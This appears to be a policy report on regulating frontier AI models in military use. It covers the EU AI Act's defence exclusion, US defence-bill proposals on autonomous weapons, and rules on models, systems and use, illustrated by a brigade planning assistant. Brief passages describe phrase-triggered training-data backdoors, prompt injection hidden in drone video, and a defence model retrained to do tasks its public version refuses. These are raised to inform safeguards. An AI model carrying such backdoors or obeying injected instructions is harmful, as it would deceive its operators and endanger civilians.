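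| The ministry builds and uses the targeting system | Excluded |
| The developer retrains the model for the ministry alone | Disputed |
| The police use the system on robbery suspects | Back within the Act |
| An intelligence service uses it on suspected spies | Excluded if the purpose is only national security |

The first duties come from selling the model. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American companies. Developers have transparency and copyright duties, which are lighter for open models. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

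A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It directs developers of the riskiest models to assess four dangers by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. By January 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it, according to Bruun and colleagues. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, while Meta refused to sign.

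The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so a defence ministry's targeting system is exempt. The exemption does not extend to the general-purpose model inside the system, so the model's developer keeps its duties under the Act.

A model retrained for the ministry is harder to classify. The military exclusion refers only to "AI systems", while the research exclusions in the same article refer to "AI systems or AI models". Since the drafters named models when they wanted to exclude them, a developer that puts a defence version on the market should still have to meet the duties for models. Modulos, which sells compliance software, also thinks the developer keeps these duties when a system goes into classified use.

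The ministry would cite another sentence in the article, under which the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. A court might accept this argument for a model that a developer trained only for one army, but it would have less reason to accept it for the model that the hospital also uses.

When the police borrow the system, its use is no longer exclusively military and the exemption ends. Under Recital 24, whoever puts a military system to civilian or policing use must make sure it complies with the Act. The Act treats profiling suspects in a criminal investigation as high-risk and requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for it. The EU has postponed these requirements until December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026, so a police force that borrowed the system today would not yet have to meet them.

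Compliance could be difficult even then. The police would need to know what data the ministry used and how it tested the system, but the ministry may have classified both. The police might have to rebuild much of the system.

Authorities might be tempted to call a criminal investigation a matter of national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. A string of robberies is plainly a police matter, but robberies that may finance a terrorist group could be a matter of public security or national security.

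Data protection law narrows the gap slightly. According to another Verfassungsblog article, court rulings limit the security exemption for personal data to processing by purely governmental authorities. A developer that ran the system for the ministry on its own servers could therefore still have duties under this law, though they would cover how it handles personal data rather than whether the targets are accurate.

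### What may not follow the model into service

Suppose the model tends to overlook a single important sentence in a long file. At the hospital, it leaves an allergy out of a summary and a patient dies. The hospital complains, and the developer investigates. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must report the incident to the EU's AI Office and can then correct the fault for every customer.

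In the ministry's system, the same weakness hides a report that a clinic has moved into a target building. The Act does not require the ministry to tell anyone. The developer may have no access to the system, just as Anthropic has no access to the Claude models that the Pentagon has installed. If the military error comes first, the hospital will keep using a model whose fault has already killed people. Excluding military use can make civilian users less safe too. A ministry could reduce this risk by describing the fault to the developer without revealing the target, place or date.

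Risk thresholds fit military use poorly for a different reason. Most of them concern a model that could help a criminal or terrorist cause serious harm. The code's four default dangers do not include a model recommending a strike on a school or giving a president rash advice in a crisis. Developers may also assess such risks, but they would need to know how the armed forces intend to use the model.

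Outside testing can also miss the defence version of a model, which may be retrained to carry out requests that the public version refuses, as a retrained OpenAI model did with cyber tasks. Government institutes that test frontier models could test defence versions too, especially if their staff have security clearances, but none of the summit texts requires this.

### Would joining the two tracks stall both?

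Supporters of the separation fear that a joint negotiation would fail on both subjects. The Geneva group on autonomous weapons works by consensus and, after eight years, had not agreed on any treaty text by the end of 2025. If rules for civilian models had to go through the same process, a state that wanted no limits on its weapons could delay safety tests for medical software. Debates about copyright or jobs would also take military negotiators' time away from the question of who approves a strike.

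The history of the UN panel supports this view. The military exclusion grew from draft to draft, so at least some governments probably cared about it. The final text passed without a vote. If the mandate had included military use, the panel might not exist.

This is a strong argument for negotiating the rules separately, but it does not justify separating the evidence. A finding that a model changes its advice when the question is in Japanese, for example, matters to both hospitals and militaries. The panel could summarise published research of this kind without proposing any limit on weapons. Its current terms appear to prevent it from examining military AI, but the General Assembly can reconsider them when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027.

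### The agreements of September 2026

Three events in one week brought discussions of military and civilian AI closer together. In one of them, on September 23, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported. The Council deals with war and peace, so it is not limited to non-military AI as the UN's scientific panel is. It had already discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The briefing let governments question the people who build the models, but it created no duties for companies or armies.

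The United States and China went a little further after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. On September 25, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The incident channel could matter more than the dialogue. If an American military AI agent strayed into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. A channel that handled only civilian incidents would be useless, since Beijing would first need to find out whose agent it was. The announcement would extend to military AI if both governments agreed to report incidents involving their armed forces, but it isn't clear from either name for the talks whether they have.

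On September 29 Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

Four of the six companies, counting xAI as part of SpaceX, also supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic signed four days after a federal appeals court upheld its exclusion from defence contracts as a supply chain risk. So the government was willing to rely on Anthropic's promises about the safety of its most powerful models while keeping those models out of its weapons.

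Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. If Clayton's office oversees the accord, it will have the clearances to ask about defence editions of models, but it will also represent agencies that use them. The outside auditors would be more independent, and could check whether a company applies its internal controls to the models it sells to the Pentagon if the Pentagon let them see those contracts and test results.

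## Rules proposed for frontier models in war

The accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 puts no duties on the armed forces. Congress had already started work on such duties, including the rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in the draft defence act for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the draft act in June by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

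In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation complained, as Senator Warren had, that federal law does little to restrict autonomous weapons. The Senate draft would not ban them either. It would direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI and create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems.

### What the Senate committee would require

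The Arms Control Association lists the requirements the draft would place on these systems. The table applies each requirement to the agent in the earlier example, which proposes a strike on a suspected missile store in a town.

| Requirement | What it could mean for the agent |
| --- | --- |
| Human supervision | An officer can follow the agent's work while it is under way |
| Means to intervene or stop | The officer can halt it before it passes coordinates to a weapon |
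| Fail-safe manual control | Staff can carry on by hand if the enemy jams or deceives the system |
| Adequate monitoring data | The officer can see which reports the agent has used |
| Records of target selection data and logic | An investigator can discover that it never checked the back entrance |
| Realistic testing | Testers include an enemy who adapts and plants false evidence |
| Repository of failures and near misses | Staff report a bad recommendation even if an officer rejected it |

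The record of "logic" is harder to supply for a language model than for older software. A program with fixed rules can print the rule it applied, but a language model's written reasons for ranking a building first may not reflect what produced the ranking. A more useful record would include the exact version of the model, all its inputs and every step it took, so that investigators could rerun the case with one report removed and see whether the ranking changed.

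The rules would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent tester, responsible for testing. This year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. If Congress passes the rules and accepts the cut, the office will have to do far more work with far fewer people.

### Whether the draft covers a planning model

The committee based its text mainly on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and added large parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The two bills treat general-purpose language models differently.

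Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would require a review of autonomous weapons and of any "artificial intelligence capability" before the Pentagon develops or fields them. The bill does not define that phrase, which in ordinary English includes a model that drafts operations orders. But it exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Coons and Reed probably did not intend this, but read literally, the bill would exempt an agent that gathers intelligence by itself and might still require a review of a chatbot that only answers questions, because the chatbot is not autonomous.

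Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), has no such exemption. It would require that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force with any AI capability that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates. That would include a planning model whose output leads to a strike. But the design features that make this possible, such as a way to intervene, are mandatory only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several apply only "when appropriate given system design".

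The committee's bill seems to keep the two approaches separate. The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has a section 1647 with the same heading as the main section of the Coons-Reed bill, and a section 1653 on human oversight of the use of force. If each section follows the proposal it resembles, a language model used for planning would fall under the general duty of human responsibility but could be left out of the review. Two other sections deal directly with AI agents, one with using them "at scale and speed" and the other with their security, so the committee clearly expects the Pentagon to have many of them.

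### How the Senate bills differ

Senator Adam Schiff introduced a third bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on the same day as Coons and Reed introduced theirs. Senator Elissa Slotkin put forward a separate proposal.

| | Coons and Reed | Kelly and Subramanyam | Schiff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, with an exemption for non-weapons | Autonomous weapons and all AI capabilities | Weapon systems whose AI recommends or engages targets or courses of action |
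| Approval before fielding | One under secretary, who consults the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The Pentagon's independent tester, for weapons that can work unsupervised | Three senior officials; most semi-autonomous weapons exempt |
| Changes to software | Approval lasts three years and extends to similar variants; testers check changes | New tests after any significant update | New review if the algorithms "materially differ" |
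| Domestic surveillance | Ban on monitoring without a warrant, with an exception for lawful activities | No ban | Detailed bans, including on purchased location data |
| Protection for suppliers that set limits | None | None | None |

Coons and Reed try to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition since the Pentagon adopted it. Their bill divides weapons into two levels according to the danger if the weapon fails, but it doesn't specify how much judgment either level requires. An officer with seven minutes for each target couldn't use it to determine whether that is enough time. Schiff's bill comes closer by allowing testers to examine whether operators have time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation, though it would be better if the bill required testers to do so.

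The three-year approval suits a missile better than a language model. If a supplier released a new version every four months, a system could go through nine versions before its next senior review. Kelly's rule is stricter, but someone would have to decide which updates are "significant".

The proposals also differ in who conducts the review. Coons and Reed give most of the job to the under secretary for research and engineering. Emil Michael, who holds that post, also runs the office that fields the Pentagon's AI. Kelly's choice, the independent tester, has less reason to hurry. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would write into law the Pentagon's existing review, which needs three officials at each stage.

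Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the committee's bill would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The original Coons-Reed version applies this ban regardless of where the data came from, but exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". As with OpenAI's contract, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that analysing purchased phone records remains legal.

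Schiff's bill closes that gap by forbidding the Pentagon to track anyone's location in the United States with purchased data unless a court order, a warrant or the law allows it. It also bans buying Americans' personal data from brokers for this kind of AI. But a later section lifts these bans, along with the weapons rules, for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which could cover software that searches phone records. This looks like a drafting mistake, because the bill elsewhere applies the bans to intelligence analysis, but it could undo most of the protection.

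None of the three bills would have helped Anthropic. Senator Chris Coons's office presented his bill as a response to the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist and discriminate against certain AI companies" (*Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026), but the bill would still let the Pentagon label another such company a supply chain risk.

The sponsors could answer that a supplier does not need to insist on a limit once Congress has enacted it. That answer works for surveillance if the ban holds, but less well for autonomous weapons, which all three bills allow and Anthropic did not want Claude to run. Congress could add a sentence that lets the Pentagon refuse to buy from a supplier over a limit disclosed before signing, but bars it from labeling the supplier a security risk for that limit. The Pentagon would probably object that it also has to keep models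 with such limits out of its contractors' products. It could do that by specifying which tasks the finished product must perform.

Schiff's bill would require the Pentagon to clarify its whistleblower procedures for everyone who develops or uses AI in national security systems, and it cites the statute that protects contractors' employees from reprisal. An engineer at a supplier who saw a forbidden use could report it to an oversight official, even if the company had no right to object.

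### The House and the unfinished negotiations

The House Armed Services Committee went further than the Senate on planning. Its version of the act would extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, because members worry about AI-generated target lists and operational plans, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Of the proposals in either chamber, this one applies most directly to the language models staff officers use.

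In July, two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced a separate bill on lethal force. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. The word "or" weakens the requirement because oversight alone would satisfy it, and an officer who watches forty drones choose their own targets is arguably providing oversight. Missile defence would be exempt.

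The same bill has a tougher rule on targets. For five years after it became law, commanders would have to verify every AI-generated target with a source that is not AI. This would have caught the missing clinic in the earlier example if the officer had opened the original reports. It would also take people. If each check took 20 minutes, a headquarters with 1,000 recommendations a day would need

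1,000 × 20 minutes ÷ 720 minutes per shift ≈ 28 reviewers

instead of ten. Some commanders would strike fewer targets, which may be part of the purpose. Lawyers would have to settle what counts as a non-AI source, because a person may look at a genuine photograph that software picked out of thousands. The five-year limit is also arbitrary. The rule would lapse on schedule whether or not the models had become reliable.

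None of this was law in mid-November. An attempt to bring the committee's bill before the full Senate failed on July 14 by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong rules in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

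Democrats then won both chambers in the November election and were due to take control in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), published on November 17, describes a Congress with little time left to negotiate a joint text. It names total defence spending as the hardest dispute, followed by military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expected the policy act and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The AI rules could therefore fail because of a dispute unrelated to AI.

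If the outgoing Congress ends without passing the bills, they lapse and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats wrote most of them, so the new majorities may be more receptive, although President Trump could veto any bill that passes.

### Proposals from outside legislatures

A statute binds one country's forces, but researchers, institutes and diplomats have proposed duties for developers and for groups of states. Most of these proposals are less detailed than the bills.

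| Proposal | Obligation | Who would carry it | How a breach might come to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A role for developers in arms control | Assess a model's effect on weapons of mass destruction before release | AI companies | Outside testers repeat the assessment |
| Commitments between states | Keep people in control of force; report incidents to one another | Governments | An accident, a leak or foreign intelligence |
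| Shared testing standards | Put each new version through the same tests | Defence ministries and suppliers | A result is missing or allies cannot reproduce it |
| Verification research | Develop ways to prove how a military used a model | Researchers, with access from states | Inspectors find records that do not match |

*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues for involving developers. It says that frontier laboratories have become powerful actors because they can change global security faster than governments can write rules, and that decisions about releasing a model can directly affect the danger from weapons of mass destruction. The pre-release assessment in the table is one duty that would follow. It would resemble the pledges companies made in Seoul, with arms control experts helping to choose the questions.

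One objection to such a role is that a company would be judging its own product while a competitor prepared to release a similar one. Companies also have no authority over how a state uses a model it has already installed. But they learn what a model can do before any government does, sometimes by months. A duty to warn governments early would make use of that knowledge without giving the company the final decision.

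Commitments between states have the opposite weakness, because governments control their own use but cannot see what others do. They can also define banned weapons too narrowly. China's 2022 proposal to the Geneva group would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Its criteria for an unacceptable weapon include that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it expands its own functions by learning. Few armies would want such a weapon. A language-model agent that an officer can switch off would fall outside the ban, even if it had chosen every target.

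European proposals have put more weight on openness. The European Leadership Network has suggested that nuclear states disclose more about their safety reviews, and this idea could extend to conventional forces. A defence ministry might tell its parliament which steps in targeting use a language model and who checks them. Parliamentary auditors could then discover whether the ministry had made a false statement. The ministry would object that the same details help an enemy find the weak step, so the auditors may need to receive some of them in secret.

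Shared tests would help allies find rare mistakes. Suppose a model recommends a protected building once in every 1,000 cases. A ministry that tests 1,000 cases has a 37 percent chance of seeing no such error. With 3,000 cases the chance falls to

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so three allies that each contributed 1,000 cases would learn much more together than separately. The United States has part of what it needs. The fiscal 2026 defence act already requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and Kelly's bill would have the independent tester publish standards for weapons within 18 months. The danger is that developers will train their models to pass tests they have seen. The allies would have to keep some cases secret, and a ministry might also hesitate to share cases that reveal what its satellites can see.

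Research on verification has the furthest to go, although it is easier to prove what a model did than to predict what it will do. A military command could run each day's log through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and give the code to an inspector. If an inquiry later asked for the log, the command would have to produce a file with the same code, and changing even one letter of the log would change the code.

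This technique would protect the records required by the Senate bills from later tampering. It would not show that the log was complete or reveal that a command was running a second, unlogged system. Domestic inspectors could question staff and look for other computers, but a rival state's inspectors probably could not, so the technique is more promising for national law than for a treaty.

### When rivals do not adopt the rules

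The most common complaint about these proposals is that they bind only the states that accept them. China and Russia are adopting military AI quickly, and an American officer who waits for approval may lose to one who does not. The Coons-Reed bill's sponsors agree that rivals are moving quickly. In the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), they call for speed but argue that human oversight "is not a brake on adoption", because it lets a military adopt AI with confidence.

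That is right about much of the package. In the earlier example, about 39 of each day's 1,000 recommendations contained an error. If half of those led to a strike on the wrong building, the force would waste about 20 weapons a day and leave the real targets standing. Testing, logs and a repository of near misses would reduce that waste regardless of what the enemy did. Chinese military researchers have complained about DeepSeek's over-aggressive tactical advice for much the same reason.

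The argument is weaker for human approval of each strike, which can cause delays even when the model is right. Coons and Reed allow for this by letting the Secretary field a weapon without continuous human monitoring after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, unless a defence committee in Congress objects within 30 days. Unlike a five-year deadline, this ties the exception to evidence. But the evidence would come from the department that wants the weapon, and a busy committee could let the 30 days pass without reading it. Requiring a report from the independent tester would make the exception safer.

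Concerns about reliability do not justify the surveillance rules, because a model that profiles protesters accurately is more dangerous to them than one that makes mistakes. Competition with China is not a reason to reject the rules, since the Pentagon would not lose a war by having to get a warrant to track someone in the United States.

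## Should a rule cover the model, the system or the use?

The defence bills in Congress attach duties to weapon systems, to "AI capabilities" and to commanders' use of force, sometimes all in one bill. This is largely why lawyers could argue over whether the bills cover a planning assistant. A rule for military AI can apply to the trained model, to the system somebody builds around it or to the task people use it for, and this choice largely determines who can enforce the rule.

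### Rules on models

Few companies train frontier models, and a regulator can reach them before an army buys a model. If testers find a fault at that stage, the developer can correct it once instead of leaving thousands of customers to work around it. Some rules on models are also easy to follow. The defence act for fiscal 2026 bars the Pentagon from using or buying AI systems from DeepSeek and from countries such as China and Russia, with case-by-case waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A purchasing officer can usually comply by checking who made the product.

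Such a ban may keep out hidden faults, but it does not help anyone judge the models it allows. A model has no fixed function, so a regulator who tests it before release must guess which of its possible uses matter. The same model may be good enough to translate a repair manual but far too unreliable to rank targets, so a single pass or fail would be wrong for one of those uses.

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that policy has focused too much on the hypothetical danger that a model helps someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and has neglected intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where armies already use AI. They think that this focus led to compute thresholds and limits on publishing weights, and that neither would keep a commercial model out of targeting.

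Khlaaf and colleagues propose an alternative that starts with the training data. Developers train commercial models on personal information they scrape from the web or buy from brokers, and an adversary could use what a model has learned to track or target the people that information describes. Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training, and to assess whether armed forces could build models without commercial sources.

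They also argue that general-purpose models lack traceability. Engineers who build safety-critical military products must document each part and where it came from, but nobody can do this for a model trained on much of the web and on the ratings of a large, scattered workforce. An attacker could plant examples in the training data that make the model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to include that phrase.

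Traceability is the better of these arguments. A record of where the data came from is useful whatever the model later does, so a rule requiring one does not depend on predicting the use. The argument about personal data is weaker for language models used in targeting, because the army usually supplies that data itself. An intelligence unit with an archive of recorded phone calls has little need for addresses that a model has memorised. Removing personal data would also make a model worse at ordinary work, such as identifying a novel's author for a library user.

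Separate military models would be expensive, and Khlaaf and colleagues accept that such models would still make mistakes and could still leak their training data through their answers. A ministry could get part of the benefit by demanding better records from commercial developers before it considers training its own model.

### Rules on systems

A system has users, data, tools and a purpose, so testers can measure how well it does its job. Armed forces already have procedures for this. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that legal reviews of new weapons must also cover a decision-support system if it forms part of a weapon or of the process for using one. Testers cannot learn from a model's weights alone how operators will behave with the system. The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* recommends testing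 this too, because an officer who trusts the system too much can turn a small error into a wrongful attack.

A rule on systems must define which systems it covers, and that definition leaves others out. In a working paper for the August talks in Geneva, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the draft text's description of lethal autonomous weapons, calling it "workable and principled". That description would support the rest of the text, but it would not help with software that only advises. In a submission available from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, Dorsey, Bo, Bode and Schwarz see a fundamental gap in the global governance of such decision-support software.

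Directive 3000.09 has a similar boundary. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, Breaking Defense reported. A research team could therefore experiment with a language model in a targeting tool before the directive applied.

Change is the harder problem, because a system that contains a language model may behave differently whenever the supplier sends a new version or an engineer connects another database. In his January memorandum, Pete Hegseth made the 30-day target for new models "a primary procurement criterion" and ordered programme managers to buy systems whose parts other companies can replace. By contrast, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

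Approval procedures have not adapted to general-purpose models. Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that permission to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer. Permission for the Army's office network does not extend to devices in the field, and one service's test results have no formal standing with another. If a supplier released a version every four months and permission took six months, troops would receive each version two months after its successor came out.

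A full review of every update would therefore leave soldiers with old models or encourage officials to waive the review. The ICRC instead recommends a new test when the intended use changes or when a modification "alters its function or effects". That is sensible for most machines but circular for a language model, because testing is the only way to learn whether a new version has different effects. It would be better to run a short comparison on every version and reserve the full review for versions that fail it or that receive new tools or tasks.

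The directive, the Pentagon's main rule on systems, is in practice already partly a rule on use. An approval no longer covers a modified autonomous weapon if the intended missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those the reviewers considered. Commanders must also use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval.

### Rules on use

The law of armed conflict mostly regulates people's conduct. The ICRC stresses that humans, not the systems they use, must comply with it. A rule that an officer must check a proposed target against the original reports also regulates conduct. It applies whether the proposal came from Claude, a copied DeepSeek model or a colleague working without AI, and it doesn't apply to a hospital that uses the same model.

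Some officials would stop there. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth defining responsible AI as truthful AI "employed securely and within the laws governing the activities of the department". Defense One (2026) similarly interprets the "any lawful use" clause to mean that AI use must meet only the legal standard for force in general, not a higher one.

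There is a reasonable case for this position, although few people have argued it at length. A commander who bombs a clinic without taking feasible precautions breaks the law whatever software the staff used. A special standard for AI could also push an army towards a less accurate tool just because fewer rules applied to it.

The case assumes that people remain equally able to apply the law, and critics doubt this. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that decision-support systems can weaken the judgment that legal compliance depends on, because users trust the systems too much and cannot see how they reach a result. An army might gradually accept a probability score in place of a legal assessment, which would leave civilians with less protection even though the law had not changed.

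Outsiders would also struggle to notice when a military broke a rule on use. *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, notes that the public does not know how often officers rejected a recommendation from the targeting tools Israel reportedly used in Gaza, or whether they understood where it came from. A rule that covers only use therefore depends heavily on the honesty of the military it restricts.

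Even Hegseth combines such rules with a rule on models. His memorandum orders benchmarks for "model objectivity" and makes them another main criterion for buying AI. If the Pentagon can test a model for ideological bias before buying it, it can also test how often the model leaves a clinic out of a summary.

Gupta and Reddie connect use with capability by defining weaponisation to include a system that needs only a trivial modification to cause harm, but not one that needs substantial retraining. A crop-monitoring model that would need such retraining to recognise tanks would therefore not count. This definition works well for models with one job. But for a general-purpose model, the trivial modification may be one typed sentence, so the definition would cover almost every capable assistant.

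### The ten cases compared

The table lists the main rule in each of the ten cases. Anthropic's limits, Microsoft's terms and Meta's licence came with a product, but they count as rules on use because they prohibit particular uses.

| Case and rule | Object | Who can observe a breach | Who can stop it | Does it survive copying of the weights? | Cost to commercial users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
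| Defence editions: trained refusals | Model | Anyone who can test that edition | The developer, before delivery | No; a holder can train them away | Low if the military has its own edition |
| Export controls: entry 4E091 | Model | The exporter; investigators after a leak | Licensing officials, before the transfer | No | High for foreign firms that host models |
| Summits and EU law: developers' duties | Model | The developer and outside testers | The developer; EU regulators for the legal duties | Only for the original developer | Testing costs, which may raise prices |
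| Agents in operations: Directive 3000.09 | System | Military testers and reviewers | Senior officials and commanders | Yes, within US forces | None directly |
| Draft US laws: tests and records | Mainly system | Testers, auditors and investigators | The Pentagon, under pressure from Congress | Yes, within US forces | None directly |
| Anthropic's two limits | Use | Officials, but not Anthropic | The Department of War | Only for a customer that agreed | None |
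| OpenAI's and Google's contracts | Use | Officials; possibly OpenAI's staff | The department; OpenAI might block requests | Only for a customer that agreed | None known |
| Microsoft's terms of service | Use | Insiders; Microsoft in part | Microsoft, on its own servers | No, if the copy runs elsewhere | Low, unless Microsoft reads customers' files |
| Meta's Llama licence | Use | Readers of research papers and tenders | Courts where the user has property | On paper, but rarely in practice | None for permitted work |
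| Nuclear promises | Use | Officials with security clearances | The state's own leaders | Yes, in states that keep them | None |

The rules that still work after a model's weights are copied are those an armed force or a state applies to itself. An American test official can test a model the same way whether it came from its developer or from a download site. Companies and licensing officials lose most of their influence once someone else holds the weights.

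But nearly everyone who can observe a breach of the surviving rules works for the government concerned. Microsoft's cutoff is the one case in which a supplier enforced a limit on a military's use, and it depended on leaks, press reporting and the supplier's control of the servers. Rules on models are easier for outsiders to check, because anyone with access to the model can repeat a test. They are also the only rules in the table that substantially burden commercial users, and the 2025 export rule was by far the most burdensome.

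No object does well on every count. A law could combine them by giving each party a duty over what it controls.

### An upgraded planning assistant

Suppose a brigade headquarters uses an AI assistant to draft supply and movement plans. The assistant reads stock levels, road reports and a list of protected sites, and an officer approves each plan. In one week, the supplier releases a new version of the model, an engineer connects the assistant to drone video, and a staff officer asks it which bridges to destroy to slow an enemy column.

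A rule limited to models would cover the new version but not the drone video. A rule limited to systems could cover both, but it might miss the question about bridges because the officer typed it into an approved product. A rule limited to use would cover that question, but only if someone noticed it.

Under a layered rule, the developer would start with disclosure. It would identify the exact version and report:

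- what it changed in the weights, the filters and the trained refusals
- which tasks the new version does worse than the old one
- what kinds of data it used, and whether they included the military's test cases
- which serious faults other customers have found
- how long it will support the old version

The developer could do this without learning anything about the brigade's plans or publishing its own training methods. Civilian customers could receive most of the same notice, and a hospital would also benefit from knowing that the new version handles long documents less well.

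The disclosure about data also makes the military's tests more credible. Pentagon testing guidance, as Courtney quotes it, requires test data that is "independent of the contractor's training data". When a model has been trained on much of the web, testers cannot confirm that independence without the developer's help. Courtney recommends a standard "AI Bill of Materials", which could record some of this information.

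Next, the military would retest. Suppose it keeps a library of 1,000 past planning problems with answers that experts have checked. The old version solves 980 of them and the new one solves 985, so the upgrade looks like an improvement. But the new version solved 17 problems that the old one failed, and failed 12 that the old one solved:

980 + 17 − 12 = 985

Testers should read those 12 answers before approving the upgrade, because the total score would not show what kind of mistakes they contain. The upgrade can go ahead if the mistakes are misspelt village names, but it should wait if three of the answers leave a clinic off the map.

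If an expert spends 15 minutes on each answer, the whole set takes 250 hours, or about a week's work for six people. That fits within Hegseth's 30 days, although building the library would take much longer. Permission to use the network may still take months, so better testing would not be the main cause of delay.

The drone video needs separate tests because an enemy could use it to feed the model false information, for example by painting misleading words on the roof of a truck. The fiscal 2026 act already orders a Pentagon security policy that covers adversarial prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The question about bridges also needs a new legal review, since the ICRC says states must update a review whenever they use such a system in a new way.

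The headquarters should also be able to keep the old version and return to it. Wei and Shu include this choice in "version sovereignty", their term for state control over when a model changes. The contract would have to allow it, and the supplier would have to fix security faults in the old version for a reasonable time.

The commander would then decide what to use the assistant for. The brigade could let the new version draft supply plans at once but forbid questions about targets until testers had checked how it answered them. The ICRC recommends restricting such systems to tasks and settings for which the armed forces have tested them. If the brigade later used the assistant to compare bridges as possible targets, a person would still have to determine that each bridge was a lawful target and that the expected civilian harm was not excessive. The commander would also set which original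 reports the staff must read and how much time they get to read them.

A commander should not have to judge whether a model's weights are sound. Nobody at a brigade headquarters can do that, so requiring a commander to sign off on them would only make the commander someone to blame.

Parts of this arrangement already exist in American law. The Pentagon team responsible for the model assessment framework in the fiscal 2026 act must also assess major AI systems by 2028 and will close by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). This schedule is too slow for individual updates, since an assessment in 2028 could describe a model that the supplier replaced the year before. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* records that the act also applies the intelligence agencies' AI policies to publicly available models that the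 agencies host in classified environments. An agency therefore cannot exempt such a model merely because the public also uses it.

For fiscal 2027, the House Armed Services Committee drafted one section on the rapid deployment of AI models and another on reporting AI incidents. Congress could usefully connect them, so that a serious incident in one unit would pause the rollout of the model version involved to other units.

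### Where responsibility could fall between the layers

Suppose the upgraded assistant proposes a fuel depot next to a clinic, and the officer approves the plan. The enemy bombs the depot and patients die. The developer had warned that the new version was less reliable with very long documents. The testers had used lists of 200 protected sites, but the brigade's list had 4,000. The commander had relied on the testers' approval. The developer, the testers and the commander could each claim to have followed the rule, although nobody had tried the new version on a list as long as the brigade's.

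The ICRC's recommendations could leave a similar gap. They assign retesting to "developers", a term that includes everyone involved in designing, developing or programming the system. The company that trained the model and the contractor that connected the drone video would both be developers, and each might expect the other to do the retesting.

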